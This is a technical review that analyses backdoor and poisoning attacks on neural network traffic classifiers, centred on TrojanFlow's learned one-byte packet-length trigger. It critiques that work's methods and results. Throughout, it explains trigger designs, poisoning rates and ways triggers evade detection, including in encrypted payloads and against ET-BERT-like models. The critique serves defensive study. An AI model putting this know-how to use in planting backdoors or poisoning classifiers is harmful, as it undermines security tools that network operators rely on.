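Ning and colleagues adapted two image triggers to compare with their own learned trigger, which succeeded more than 99% of the time. The simpler adaptation, 1D-BadNet, is based on the bright patch in BadNets. The maximum packet length, 1,514 bytes, takes the place of the maximum pixel value, 255, so the trigger is 16 consecutive packets of that length at the end of a 256-packet flow.

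The other adaptation, 1D-SIG, uses a wave. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, had added faint stripes to photographs of traffic signs. The change in brightness at row $i$ and column $j$ follows a sine wave across the image:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the number of waves (6), and $\Delta$ is the strength of the stripes (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). In this clean-label attack, Barni and colleagues added the stripes to a fifth of the target class's training images. Results were mixed even on images, with success ranging from 26% to 93% depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes at test time. These figures are averages over the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

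In 1D-SIG, the wave runs along the sequence of packets with a strength of 350 bytes, or 23% of the maximum packet length. The stripes in the training images had a strength of only 8% of the maximum brightness. Half of a sine wave lies below zero and packets should not shrink, so an attacker would have to raise the wave or cut off its lower half. Ning and colleagues do not specify which they did.

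They tested both triggers on ten applications from ISCXVPN2016, with 1,000 samples of each, and made each application the target class in turn. Two of the models read packet lengths. A third, a convolutional network similar to Deep Packet, reads bytes, so its triggers altered byte values.

| Model | Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, reads lengths | 1D-BadNet | 12.2% | 96.6% | 9.2% |
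| Convolutional, reads lengths | 1D-SIG | 62.1% | 94.7% | 40.6% |
| GRU, reads lengths | 1D-BadNet | 11.8% | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| GRU, reads lengths | 1D-SIG | 55.5% | 91.8% | 40.6% |
| Convolutional, reads bytes | 1D-BadNet | 82.6% | 96.4% | Not given |
| Convolutional, reads bytes | 1D-SIG | 78.7% | 96.8% | Not given |

On packet lengths, the adapted image triggers were ineffective and had high overhead. In a flow of 256 packets averaging 600 bytes, for example, 1D-BadNet would raise 16 average packets to 1,514 bytes, adding 14,624 bytes to the original 153,600, or 9.5%. The wave trigger adds more bytes because it changes the whole flow instead of a sixteenth of it. Most of the detection methods that Ning and colleagues tried found both triggers.

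The same models were also tested on identifying VPN traffic. The byte-reading network gave similar results, with success rates of 80.1% for 1D-BadNet and 75.1% for 1D-SIG. For the models that read lengths, the published success rates are identical to those for identifying applications, although the clean accuracies differ. This looks like a copying error, so the VPN figures do not confirm the poor results on lengths.

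The results also don't include a test of a model trained without the backdoor on the same triggered traffic. Sixteen full packets could make a chat session look more like video streaming to any classifier, so the backdoor may not be the cause of some of the 12.2%.

### Does slicing explain the failure?

Ning and colleagues attribute the failure of 1D-BadNet on packet lengths to slicing, which cuts a flow into segments that match the classifier's fixed input size. Slicing can remove a trigger that covers only a small part of the flow.

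Suppose a flow has 1,000 packets, the trigger occupies packets 500 to 515, and the classifier receives 256 consecutive packets from a random point. This window can start at any packet from 1 to 745. To contain the whole trigger, it must start at packet 260 or later, so that it reaches packet 515, and no later than packet 500. That leaves 241 positions out of 745, or about 32%. Another 30 positions catch part of the trigger, and the remaining 474, nearly 64%, miss it completely. For a trigger of $k$ packets well away from the ends of a flow of $N$ packets, a random window of $w$ packets contains all of it with probability

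$$P = \frac{w-k+1}{N-w+1}$$

Slicing can weaken a backdoor both in training and in use. A training window that misses the trigger keeps the false label, so the model trains on mislabelled ordinary traffic. After deployment, a window without the trigger cannot activate the backdoor. When windows are chosen at random, the ends of a flow are the worst places for a trigger. If the trigger in the example occupied the last 16 packets, as in 1D-BadNet, only one window in 745 would contain all of it.

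*TrojanFlow* joins each training flow to the one before it and takes a random window of 256 packets from the resulting 512, which gives 257 possible windows. How much this slicing affected the experiments depends on which of the two flows carry the 1D-BadNet trigger, and that is unclear. If only the later flow carries it, just 16 windows (6%) contain any of the trigger, and only one of those contains all of it. The trigger would then rarely appear in training, and slicing would be a convincing explanation.

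But the training equation also uses an altered version of the earlier flow. If both flows carry the trigger, the two runs of full packets are exactly 256 packets apart, and every window contains 16 trigger packets, although they may be split between its two ends. Slicing would then remove almost nothing. Ning and colleagues wrote the equation for their learned trigger and do not explain how they applied it to 1D-BadNet.

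The other results only partly support the slicing explanation. The wave in 1D-SIG covers the whole flow, so slicing cannot cut it out, and it worked far more often than the short run of full packets. But it failed more than a third of the time on both models that take packet lengths as input, which slicing does not obviously explain.

The byte-reading network classifies one packet at a time and needs no slicing. 1D-BadNet's success rate was 70 percentage points higher on this network than on the convolutional network that reads lengths, while 1D-SIG's was only 17 points higher. We would expect this if slicing mainly hurt the short trigger. However, the byte-reading network also takes 1,500 values instead of 256, has filters of different widths and receives a different kind of data, so the results may have other causes.

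The data around the trigger may matter more than any of these. Full packets are common in ordinary traffic, so a run of 16 may not be unusual in a download. Byte vectors, by contrast, usually end in zero padding because most packets are too short to fill them. Lotfollahi and colleagues found that about 96% of packets in ISCXVPN2016 had less than 1,480 bytes after the IP header. A run of bytes with the value 255 would stand out against those zeros. Ning and colleagues do not say where in the packet they put the byte triggers, so this explanation remains a guess. The padding exists only in the model's input, so an attacker with real traffic could not write a trigger there without making the packet longer.

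In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that time series models do not easily learn simple triggers, because the ordinary signal tends to overwhelm them. A series also has fewer values than an image, which makes it harder for a trigger to be both effective and inconspicuous. These difficulties are unrelated to slicing and could help explain the mediocre results of 1D-SIG. They explain those of 1D-BadNet less well, because Jiang and colleagues kept their triggers within a tenth of the signal's range, or about 150 bytes on the scale of packet lengths, and 1D-BadNet's jump to 1,514 bytes is usually much larger.

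Training the same length-reading model with the same trigger, but without slicing, would help distinguish between these explanations, but *TrojanFlow* does not report such a test. Slicing is a plausible cause of 1D-BadNet's low success rate, but the published results do not establish it as the main cause.

Random slices may also not reflect what operators do. FastFlow, the classifier by Babaria and colleagues, works from the start of a flow, and YaTC uses only the first five packets of a session, according to *Less is More* (2025). Such a classifier would always receive a trigger in the opening packets but never one at the end of a 256-packet flow. Even when the window's starting point is fixed, its length still matters. *NetGuise* (2026) attacks untampered classifiers by altering the first 30 packets, and the attack's success rate fell from 82.4% to 26.1% when the classifier read 100 packets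 instead of 30.

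## Packet-length triggers

Ning and colleagues compared 1D-BadNet and 1D-SIG with a learned trigger that differs for every flow. A neural network called the trigger generator takes a flow's packet lengths and calculates how many bytes to add to each packet. The attacker trains it together with the classifier until the classifier responds to changes of a single byte. The trigger added 0.02% to the traffic, yet the attack almost always succeeded. However, the result comes from one dataset, and the way the researchers seem to have cut it into samples probably made the attack look more reliable than it would be on new traffic.

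### Training the generator with the classifier

The attacker in *TrojanFlow* trains the classifier, supplies it to the victim and keeps the generator. The victim checks the classifier's accuracy on clean traffic before using it. The sender and receiver of the triggered traffic both know about the extra bytes.

Let $x_t$ be the list of packet lengths in the current flow and $x_{t-1}$ the list for the flow before it. Each list has $n$ entries, 256 in the experiments. A hat, as in $\hat{x}_{t-1}$, marks a list to which the attacker has already added bytes. The generator $G$ is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it back to the original size. It receives both lists, $2n$ numbers in all, and its output becomes a list $m$ of bytes to add:

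$$m = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(G(\hat{x}_{t-1}, x_t)),\ 0,\ \infty\big)$$

Rounding gives whole bytes, and the clamp replaces negative values with zero, so that no packet shrinks. The preceding flow already has its trigger, so the attacker discards the first half of $m$ and adds the second half to the current flow:

$$\hat{x}_t = \mathrm{clamp}\big(x_t + m_{n+1:2n},\ 0,\ v\big)$$

Here $v$ is the maximum packet length, 1,514 bytes. Three packets show the effect of both limits:

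| | Packet 1 | Packet 2 | Packet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 100 | 1,514 | 620 |
| Generator's output | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Rounded | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Negative values set to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Length with trigger | 101 | 1,514 | 620 |

The second packet is full and cannot carry its extra byte, so only the first packet changes. If all the packets were full, the flow would be unchanged, and no classifier could distinguish it from a clean one.

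The classifier $C$ trains on two versions of the data:

$$L_{CE} = \mathrm{CE}\big(C(\mathrm{slice}(\hat{x}_{t-1}, \hat{x}_t)),\, y_t\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(C(\mathrm{slice}(x_{t-1}, x_t)),\, y\big)$$

As before, $y$ is the correct class and $y_t$ is the target class. CE is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the desired class. It is 0.11 when $p = 0.9$ and 2.3 when $p = 0.1$. The slice function takes a random window of 256 packets from the two flows. The first term covers poisoned samples and the second covers clean ones, as in BadNets.

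The generator has a loss of its own, which adds a penalty for the size of the trigger:

$$L_G = L_{CE} + \lambda\, L_2(m)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $L_2(m)$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $m$. Adding 16 bytes to one packet gives a penalty of 16, while adding one byte to each of 16 packets gives a penalty of only 4, so the penalty favours small additions spread over many packets. A penalty on the total number of bytes added would be 16 in both cases.

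Ning and colleagues train the two networks alternately on each batch. They first compute triggers with the current generator and adjust the classifier to reduce $L_{CE}$. They then hold the classifier fixed and adjust the generator to reduce $L_G$. The clean term does not depend on the trigger, so only the poisoned term and the size penalty affect the generator. Both steps reduce the loss on poisoned flows. The first makes the classifier more sensitive to the generator's current triggers, and the second moves the triggers towards changes that the classifier already detects. Someone looking for an adversarial example can adjust only the changes to the input, because the model is already fixed.

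### What the equations leave out

The equations, taken literally, would not train the generator. Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a parameter changed slightly. If the generator's output changes slightly, say from 0.80 to 0.81, it still rounds to 1, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere for both the size penalty and the poisoned term.

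A common remedy, the straight-through estimator, rounds the numbers when computing the loss but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. The developer could also train on unrounded numbers and round them only at the end, but the classifier could then learn to recognise a length such as 100.3 bytes, which no real packet has and which rounding would remove. *TrojanFlow* mentions neither method, but the triggers it reports are in whole bytes, so the tests presumably included rounding.

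A similar question applies to one of the two classifiers, a GRU network modelled on FS-Net with an embedding layer that turns each packet length into 128 numbers. If this layer is a lookup table, as is usual, each length selects a row. Gradients can then adjust the numbers in the row, but they don't show whether a longer packet would have been better, so the generator would need a workaround here too. Such workarounds exist, so none of this makes the results implausible, but another team could not reproduce the method from the published equations alone.

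The generator is also difficult to use on some live traffic, because it needs all 256 packet lengths of the current flow to compute how many bytes to add to the first packet. An attacker who sends a prepared file or a scripted exchange knows these lengths in advance. In a voice call or a chat, the later packets do not exist yet, so the attacker would have to delay the traffic or predict it. Ning and colleagues describe the generator as working in real time, but do not explain where the later lengths would come from.

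### Results and overhead

Ning and colleagues used the same ten applications as for 1D-BadNet and 1D-SIG, including Facebook chat, Netflix and Skype, again with 1,000 samples of each. In each run, they poisoned 20% of the samples from the nine non-target applications. They tested the models by four-fold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the samples and testing on the rest, with each quarter serving once as the test set.

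The researchers attacked the GRU network and a one-dimensional convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. A version for payload bytes gave similar success rates. They also trained the flow-based models to identify VPN traffic.

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Applications | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| GRU | Applications | 98.3% | 99.8% |
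| Convolutional | VPN traffic | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| GRU | VPN traffic | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The success rates for the two tasks are identical to the last digit, and the same is true for 1D-BadNet and 1D-SIG. Six exact matches between separate experiments very likely result from a copying error, so application identification is the only task with usable flow-based results.

On that task, the backdoored models had higher clean accuracy than the models carrying the adapted image triggers. Clean accuracies of 97.6% and 98.3% are high enough for a victim to accept the models, but *TrojanFlow* does not report accuracy for the same networks trained without a backdoor, so these figures do not show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy.

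The overhead is low enough to need checking. Ning and colleagues report that the trigger adds either 0 or 1 byte to each packet. They give no mean packet length, but if it was 700 bytes, an overhead of 0.02% means an average addition of

$$0.0002 \times 700 = 0.14 \text{ bytes per packet}$$

The reported overhead of 0.02% amounts to one extra byte in about every seven packets. A flow of 256 packets with a mean length of 700 bytes would contain 179,200 bytes and gain only about 36. Adding a byte to every packet would have produced an overhead of 0.14%, so the two statements are compatible provided that most packets gain nothing. For a chat session with a mean packet length of 200 bytes, the same overhead would allow one extra byte in 25 packets, or about ten in a flow of 256.

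Spreading the bytes out protects the trigger from slicing, because any window of 256 packets will contain some of them, whereas it could miss the 16 full packets of 1D-BadNet. But FastFlow, which labels a typical flow after about eight packets, would receive only about one trigger byte before labeling it. An attacker could train a generator for such short inputs, but would probably have to add more bytes per packet.

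### Why one byte might be enough

Ning and colleagues speculate that such a small trigger is effective because the generator and the classifier train together, and because the trigger is sample-specific, which lets the generator find the smallest change that works for each flow. They support these explanations with pictures of what the classifier responds to.

They made saliency maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the result. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses the outputs of a network's filters. If filter $k$ has output $A_i^k$ at position $i$, and $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, the standard formula for the map is

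$$M_i^c = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_i^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_i^k}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. A filter gets a large weight $\alpha_k^c$ if raising its output would raise the score for class $c$.

Ning and colleagues tested a randomly chosen Facebook chat sample on a classifier whose target class was Netflix. The map for the clean version highlighted stretches of small packets with varying lengths, which are typical of chat. With the trigger added, the classifier labelled the sample as Netflix, and the map highlighted the large packets, which are typical of video. A second classifier, with Facebook chat as its target, showed the reverse on a Netflix sample. The researchers conclude that the trigger makes the model base its label on the wrong features.

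The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the map depends on the class $c$. Ning and colleagues computed each map for the class the model predicted, so the clean map shows support for Facebook chat and the triggered map shows support for Netflix. Maps for these two classes would differ even for a single unaltered sample. A fairer test would compute the Netflix map for both versions of the chat sample and look for differences near the added bytes. The published maps also cover only one sample per classifier.

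Ning and colleagues also examined the classifier's feature space, the internal numbers from which it makes its decision. They used t-SNE, which plots points with many coordinates in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. After ten rounds of training, the flows with the learned trigger formed a separate cluster beside the clean samples of the target class, while flows with the 1D-BadNet and 1D-SIG triggers were scattered among the other classes. This would explain why clean accuracy stays high even though a clean flow and its triggered copy are almost identical but have different labels. If the classifier maps the copy to a separate region, it can draw a boundary between the two without affecting clean samples.

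The t-SNE plot agrees with the success rates but adds little, because a classifier that puts nearly all triggered flows in the target class must represent them in a way that its last layer can separate from the other classes. Distances between clusters in t-SNE plots are also unreliable. Confusion matrices, which count how often a model mistakes one class for another, are better evidence about the clean samples. After 200 rounds with Facebook chat as the target, the models with the adapted image triggers wrongly assigned more samples to that class than the model with the learned trigger did.

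The trigger may also work in a simpler way, by producing packet lengths that are rare in clean traffic. Programs often send messages of a few standard sizes. If an application's regular status message always makes a 97-byte packet, and 98-byte packets almost never occur, adding one byte creates a rare length, much like the bright pixel in BadNets. If the GRU network uses an embedding layer, which works as a lookup table, it can learn unrelated numbers for 97 and 98, making the difference easy to detect. The convolutional network did almost as well without an embedding layer, so the lookup table cannot be the whole explanation.

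Two more experiments would help separate these possibilities. One would use a fixed pattern, such as one extra byte in every seventh packet, with the same poisoning rate. If it worked nearly as well as the learned trigger, the trigger would not need to be sample-specific. The other would test the value of joint training by training the generator against a finished classifier, then freezing the generator while a new classifier learned the backdoor. The 1D-BadNet and 1D-SIG results can't settle either question, because those triggers also differ from the learned one in size, shape and position.

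### Repeated packets in the data

The biggest doubt about the results comes from the number of packets. Ning and colleagues extracted 200,032 packets and randomly cut the traffic into 10,000 samples of 256 packets. The samples together have room for 2,560,000 packets, so each packet must appear on average in

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 256}{200{,}032} \approx 12.8$$

samples. If every application supplied a tenth of the packets, each had about 20,000. That is enough for 78 separate samples, not 1,000.

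*TrojanFlow* describes cutting the samples before dividing them into four parts. If so, the training and test samples almost certainly overlap. With 750 training samples per application, starting at random points, a typical packet from a test sample would also be in nearly ten training samples, and the chance that it was in none would be less than 1 in 10,000. The overlap would be much smaller if the researchers had divided the original captures before cutting them, or if the figure of 200,032 is a mistake, but nothing in the paper indicates either.

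Overlap between training and test data makes clean accuracy easier to achieve, because a network can memorize particular sequences of packet lengths instead of learning how an application behaves. It may help the backdoor even more. A classifier that has memorized the exact lengths in a capture can detect that one of them is a byte too long. In a new flow, it has no original lengths to compare with, so the same extra byte could pass for normal variation. The generator also benefits, since it was trained on nearly the same flows. A 99.6% success rate on overlapping samples is therefore compatible with a much lower rate on new traffic.

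Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that the classifiers they reviewed do well on test data but fail to generalise to real networks. However, FS-Net lost little accuracy on traffic from another period in tests by Xian, Zeng and colleagues, which suggests that the clean accuracy of a length-based classifier may depend little on overlap between training and test traffic. Those tests did not include triggers, so they do not show how a backdoor that depends on one-byte differences would behave.

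The lack of encryption in ISCXVPN2016 matters less here than it does for payload-based classifiers, but a one-byte trigger still needs exact lengths. Under the older CBC ciphers, padding would usually absorb an extra byte, but in about one case in 16 the byte would start a new block and add 16 bytes. In a message that fills several packets, the extra byte would lengthen only the last packet, even if the generator had chosen a different one. Ning and colleagues report no test in which the altered packets crossed a real network, so it is unknown how these changes would affect the success rate.

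### Padding by hand and added packets

Holodnak, Brown and colleagues also used packet lengths in their 2022 workshop paper, *Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers*. Severi and colleagues, two of whom worked on that paper, describe its attack as padding individual packets to poison them.

In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) argue that the padding attack assumes too much by giving the attacker access to the feature extractor, the software that turns packets into the classifier's input. This access helps little if the input is a list of packet lengths, which anyone who records the traffic can compile. It helps more if the input consists of statistics over many packets, because the attacker then needs to know how each change will affect those statistics.

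Chathoth and Lee assume a weaker attacker, who controls a single device and supplies recordings of its harmless traffic for training. The labels stay correct, and the victim gets examples of malicious traffic from trusted sources. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses but has no access to the model, its training or the software that computes the features.

The trigger is a short burst of extra packets, all of the same length. Existing packets keep their lengths, so the attacker can add the trigger even when those packets are full. The burst never appears in malicious training traffic, so the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign that traffic is harmless. The attacker later adds the same burst to malicious traffic.

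The classifiers in these experiments use 115 statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of packet sizes for each sender. A simplified calculation shows how strongly a burst can affect them. Ten packets of 74 bytes have a mean length of 74 and a standard deviation of 0. If the attacker adds three packets of 150 bytes, the mean becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 74 + 3 \times 150}{13} \approx 91.5$$

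and the standard deviation rises to about 32. The attacker doesn't need to run the feature extractor to know that both numbers will go up.

The data came from a simulated industrial control system and from nine internet-connected household and office devices. With 2% of the training data taken from poisoned recordings, 97% to 98% of triggered samples passed as harmless for three types of attack, including two that flood a network with messages. The rate was 78% for attacks that intercept traffic between two machines and 39% for Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. Chathoth and Lee suggest that the rate was lower for Mirai because its dataset was small and each device contributed few packets. Shorter gaps between the trigger packets made the backdoor more effective.

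The backdoor also worked on all the classifiers trained on different groups of features to recognise one type of attack. It worked best on those trained on packet-size features, ahead of those trained on timing features or the full set of 115. Longer bursts raised the success rate too, because they shift the statistics further.

Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. Adding ordinary-looking packets to malicious traffic dilutes its statistics, which might also make a classifier without the backdoor more likely to let it through. Chathoth and Lee do not report how such a classifier handles the triggered traffic. They compare the backdoor attack with one that relabels malicious training samples as harmless. That attack needs to change between 15% and 80% of the labels to get all malicious traffic past the classifier. Because it aims for complete success and uses no trigger, the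 comparison does not isolate the effect of the backdoor.

Weaker access also requires a larger trigger. In one recording that Chathoth and Lee show, six trigger packets of 150 bytes sit between a 74-byte request and its 74-byte reply. The trigger is about six times as large as the exchange around it, whereas the learned trigger of *TrojanFlow* adds one byte for every 5,000. Even so, a widely used packet-analysis program showed no warnings about the burst, which Chathoth and Lee designed to look like normal network activity. An operator who measured traffic volume would have a better chance of spotting it.

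A trigger can also be easy to insert into a table of features and hard to send over a network. Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification*, attacked classifiers that use 216 features per flow. Their program starts with a set of candidate triggers, combines and randomly alters them, and mostly keeps the ones with the highest score:

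$$f = \mathrm{ASR} - \gamma\,\mathrm{CAD}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, CAD is the loss of clean accuracy, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Each candidate specifies which features to change and what values to give them. When the attacker could poison the training data directly, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 93% and 96%.

Nazzal and colleagues wrote these values directly into the feature lists without constructing packets that would produce them. Their attack therefore does not solve the inverse feature-mapping problem, and some of the chosen combinations may be impossible in real traffic. They call their triggers input-tailored, but each attacker-controlled participant runs the search once on its whole training set and uses the resulting trigger for every sample it poisons. The generator in *TrojanFlow* computes a new trigger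 for each flow, in the form of a number of bytes that a sender could, in principle, add to each packet.

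## Payload-byte triggers

A payload-based classifier such as Deep Packet labels each packet from its byte values, so an attacker can try to fit the whole trigger into one packet. *TrojanFlow* reports success rates above 99% for this kind of trigger. But the researchers altered stored packets and do not report testing whether a receiver could still decrypt them.

### TrojanFlow on single packets

The payload version keeps the learned trigger generator, but neither the generator nor the classifier receives the preceding flow. Slicing no longer matters because each packet is a complete input. Ning and colleagues truncate each packet to 1,500 byte values or pad it with zeros to that length. The classifier is again a convolutional network, with filters nine and three values wide.

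If $x$ is the list of 1,500 values and $G$ is the generator, the earlier equations become

$$m = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(G(x)),\ 0,\ \infty\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{clamp}(x + m,\ 0,\ 255)$$

The paper gives an upper limit only for packet lengths, so the limit of 255 is inferred from the largest value a byte can hold. An entry of 1 in $m$ here raises the value of an existing byte by 1, for example from 40 to 41, without changing the packet's length, whereas for packet lengths it meant one extra byte.

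On the ten applications, the backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and an attack success rate of 99.8%. On VPN traffic, its clean accuracy was 99.0% and the attack success rate was 99.3%. The two adapted image triggers succeeded less often on this network and left it less accurate on clean VPN traffic, at 94.9% for 1D-BadNet and 92.6% for 1D-SIG.

These results avoid two problems with the packet-length experiments. The success rates differ between the two tasks, so there is no sign of a copying error. The 200,032 packets are more than enough for 10,000 single-packet samples, so the samples need not overlap, although packets from the same connection could still be in both the training and test data.

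The generator is also easier to use on live traffic, since it needs only the current packet and not 256 packet lengths in advance. But it needs the packet's bytes in their final form, so the attacker has to apply the trigger after encryption.

*TrojanFlow* omits two details that affect how its payload-byte results should be interpreted. It reports the trigger's size only for packet lengths, so the changes to the bytes may be much larger than one unit. It also does not say whether the 1,500 values include packet headers. Ning and colleagues describe the input as payload, but the network they imitate, by Lotfollahi and colleagues, also takes the IP header as input. If the headers are included, a generator could create an almost perfect trigger by changing the first byte, which is 69 in an ordinary IPv4 packet, to 70. However, that byte encodes the length of the header, so other machines would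 misread the packet.

### How a small change can show in random bytes

Properly encrypted data look like independent random bytes, with every value from 0 to 255 equally likely. Suppose an attacker adds 1 to every byte and lets 255 wrap around to 0. If $X$ is a random byte, the chance that the result has a particular value $v$ is

$$P(X + 1 \equiv v \bmod 256) = P(X \equiv v - 1 \bmod 256) = \frac{1}{256}$$

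The altered bytes are exactly as random as the originals, whether the attacker adds 1, adds 7, or adds a different fixed number at each position. No classifier can learn to detect such a trigger, because triggered and clean packets have the same distribution.

The result changes completely if the attacker adds 1 only to the odd bytes:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 | Byte 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
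| Original | 37 | 200 | 91 | 14 | 255 |
| 1 added to every byte | 38 | 201 | 92 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 added to odd bytes only | 38 | 200 | 92 | 14 | 0 |

Every byte in the last row is even. In random data, 100 bytes would all be even in only one of every $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) packets, yet creating this pattern changes each byte by only half a unit on average. The trigger is visible because the amount added to each byte depends on that byte's value. An attacker could use as few as 16 chosen bytes. Making them all even takes about eight changes of one unit, and random data would match the pattern once in 65,536 packets.

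Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a byte is, also shows the difference. Random bytes have the maximum entropy of 8 bits. Adding 1 to each byte leaves the entropy unchanged, while making every byte even lowers it to 7. After removing plaintext flows from ISCXVPN2016, Liu and colleagues measured 7.97 bits for its direct traffic and 7.95 for its VPN traffic, so a drop to 7 would be far outside the normal range.

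Large changes do not need to depend on the input. 1D-BadNet overwrites bytes with the value 255, and 16 of those in a row would occur by chance once in $2^{128}$ attempts. Even adding a fixed number can leave a trace if values stop at 255 instead of wrapping around, as they do in the clamp function above. Adding 1 to every byte would then remove all the zeros and double the number of 255s. A packet with 1,460 random bytes contains no zeros with probability

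$$\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{1460} \approx 0.003$$

so their absence would be a fairly reliable sign of the trigger.

A pattern in the data may still be hard for a particular network to learn. A convolutional network receives bytes as numbers, so to separate odd from even it would have to change its response 255 times as the byte value rises from 0 to 255. A model like ET-BERT, which looks up a separate vector for each token, could learn the distinction more easily. Joint training might lead the generator to a rule that suits the network better. The odd-and-even rule shows that a small trigger in random bytes is possible, but Ning and colleagues do not analyse what rule their generator learned.

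### Restoring the original bytes

*TrojanFlow* requires the receiver to remove the trigger. This is straightforward when the trigger is extra bytes at the end of a packet, but much harder when the trigger changes existing bytes. Under the odd-and-even rule, for example, a receiver that gets a byte with value 38 cannot tell whether the original was 37 or 38.

A classifier cannot detect a trigger in random bytes if the trigger keeps the packet the same length and the receiver can always recover the original from the altered bytes alone. Such a trigger never turns two originals into the same altered packet, so every possible string of that length comes from exactly one original. If all originals are equally likely, all altered packets are too, and they look just as random as clean ones.

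The sender can avoid this by sending the missing information separately, which makes the packet longer. For example, making 16 bytes even erases the lowest bit of each, and those 16 bits fit in two extra bytes. Ning and colleagues do not describe such a step for the payload version. Their generator would also make restoration difficult, because it computes the changes from the original packet, which the receiver does not have. If the receiver cannot restore every byte, the authentication tag will not match and the data are lost.

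### Padding and plaintext as explanations

The generator may not have needed a subtle rule for random bytes, because much of its input was probably zero padding. Most packets in ISCXVPN2016 are too short to fill 1,500 values. A 300-byte packet is followed by 1,200 zeros in the classifier's input, and a single 1 among them would be easy to detect.

The generator's size penalty would favour such a trigger, because no change is smaller than turning one zero into a 1. On a real network, a 1 at position 1,000 would lengthen the 300-byte packet by 700 bytes. A 1 directly after the data would add only one byte, but the trigger would then partly be a change in packet length.

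Plaintext is another easy target, and most sessions in this dataset show no sign of TLS or QUIC encryption. For example, many web requests start with GET. Adding 1 to the first byte changes this to HET, which clean traffic would almost never contain. A neural network could learn to recognize HET without detecting any pattern in ciphertext. The web server would reject the altered request unless something restored the original byte first.

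Repeating the attack with the same network and poisoning rate, but with different data, would separate these explanations:

| Version of the experiment | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original data, but the generator cannot change the padding | Whether the attack needs the zero-filled space |
| Random bytes in place of the payload, but the generator can change the padding | Whether the attack needs plaintext |
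| Random bytes, and the generator cannot change the padding | Whether the attack can work on random-looking data alone |

The last version is essential because padding and plaintext could each be sufficient on their own. Removing only one would then leave the success rate high and wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The experimenter should also hide the headers and repeat the last version on real TLS 1.3 ciphertext, such as the CipherSpectrum data from Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

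With random bytes and no headers, the classifier would have little information about the application apart from packet length, so clean accuracy would fall. That would not count against the attack. It would be more useful to compare the shares of triggered and untouched packets that the model puts in the target class. If the model could only guess among ten equally common classes, it would put about 10% of untouched packets in the target class.

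Shuffling the bytes of triggered packets would help show whether the trigger depends on byte order. A packet whose bytes are all even stays that way in any order, whereas shuffling destroys a pattern at fixed positions. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the payloads of all five packets in their test on TLS 1.3 traffic, accuracy fell to 63.28%, nearly as low as with random bytes. Byte frequencies alone were therefore of little use to their model. A backdoored model could behave differently, because an attacker can deliberately change those frequencies.

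### Hidden triggers and malicious traffic

*A steganographic backdoor attack scheme on encrypted traffic* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that uses steganography, the hiding of information in data that look ordinary. A common technique for images replaces the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the brightness by at most one unit. Setting all those bits to zero would make every value even, much like the rule for odd bytes described above.

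The comparison with images is limited because changing a ciphertext byte by one would make the receiver reject the record, whereas a viewer will not notice a pixel that is one unit brighter. A trigger hidden in packet lengths or a cleartext field would avoid this rejection.

In *Escape method of malicious traffic based on backdoor attack*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose harmless traffic as the target class. They mixed poisoned samples into the training data and trained a separate model for each of several triggers. They then compared how well different kinds of malicious traffic got past each model and how much each backdoor affected normal performance, and concluded that the method was effective. Comparing triggers is useful because one that works on one type of malicious traffic may fail on another, as Chathoth and Lee found with their bursts of extra packets.

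### Bytes at the start of packets

The position of a byte trigger matters as well as its content. Jing, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adversarial Pre-Padding* with AdvTraffic, a system that protects users from traffic analysis by altering packets to confuse ET-BERT and similar models. AdvTraffic is an adversarial attack on normally trained models rather than a backdoor, but it shows which bytes these models depend on.

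The researchers first gave ET-BERT only the beginning of each packet, after removing the IP header and the port numbers:

| Bytes available | Accuracy on TLS 1.3 applications | Accuracy on VPN data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 16 | 92.7% | 83.6% |
| 32 | 99.95% | 99.4% |
| 128 | 99.95% | 99.7% |

The first 16 bytes are all within the TCP header, so ET-BERT identified more than nine in ten TLS 1.3 packets without any payload.

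AdvTraffic changes four TCP header fields (the sequence number, acknowledgement number, window size and urgent pointer) and inserts extra bytes, 32 in the tests, just before the payload. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses these bytes one at a time. In the main test, the network had access only to the label that ET-BERT gave each packet, and it received a reward when the label changed.

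| Change to each packet | Accuracy on VPN data | Accuracy on Tor data | Accuracy on TLS 1.3 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Random bytes at the end | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Random bytes at the start | 33.3% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
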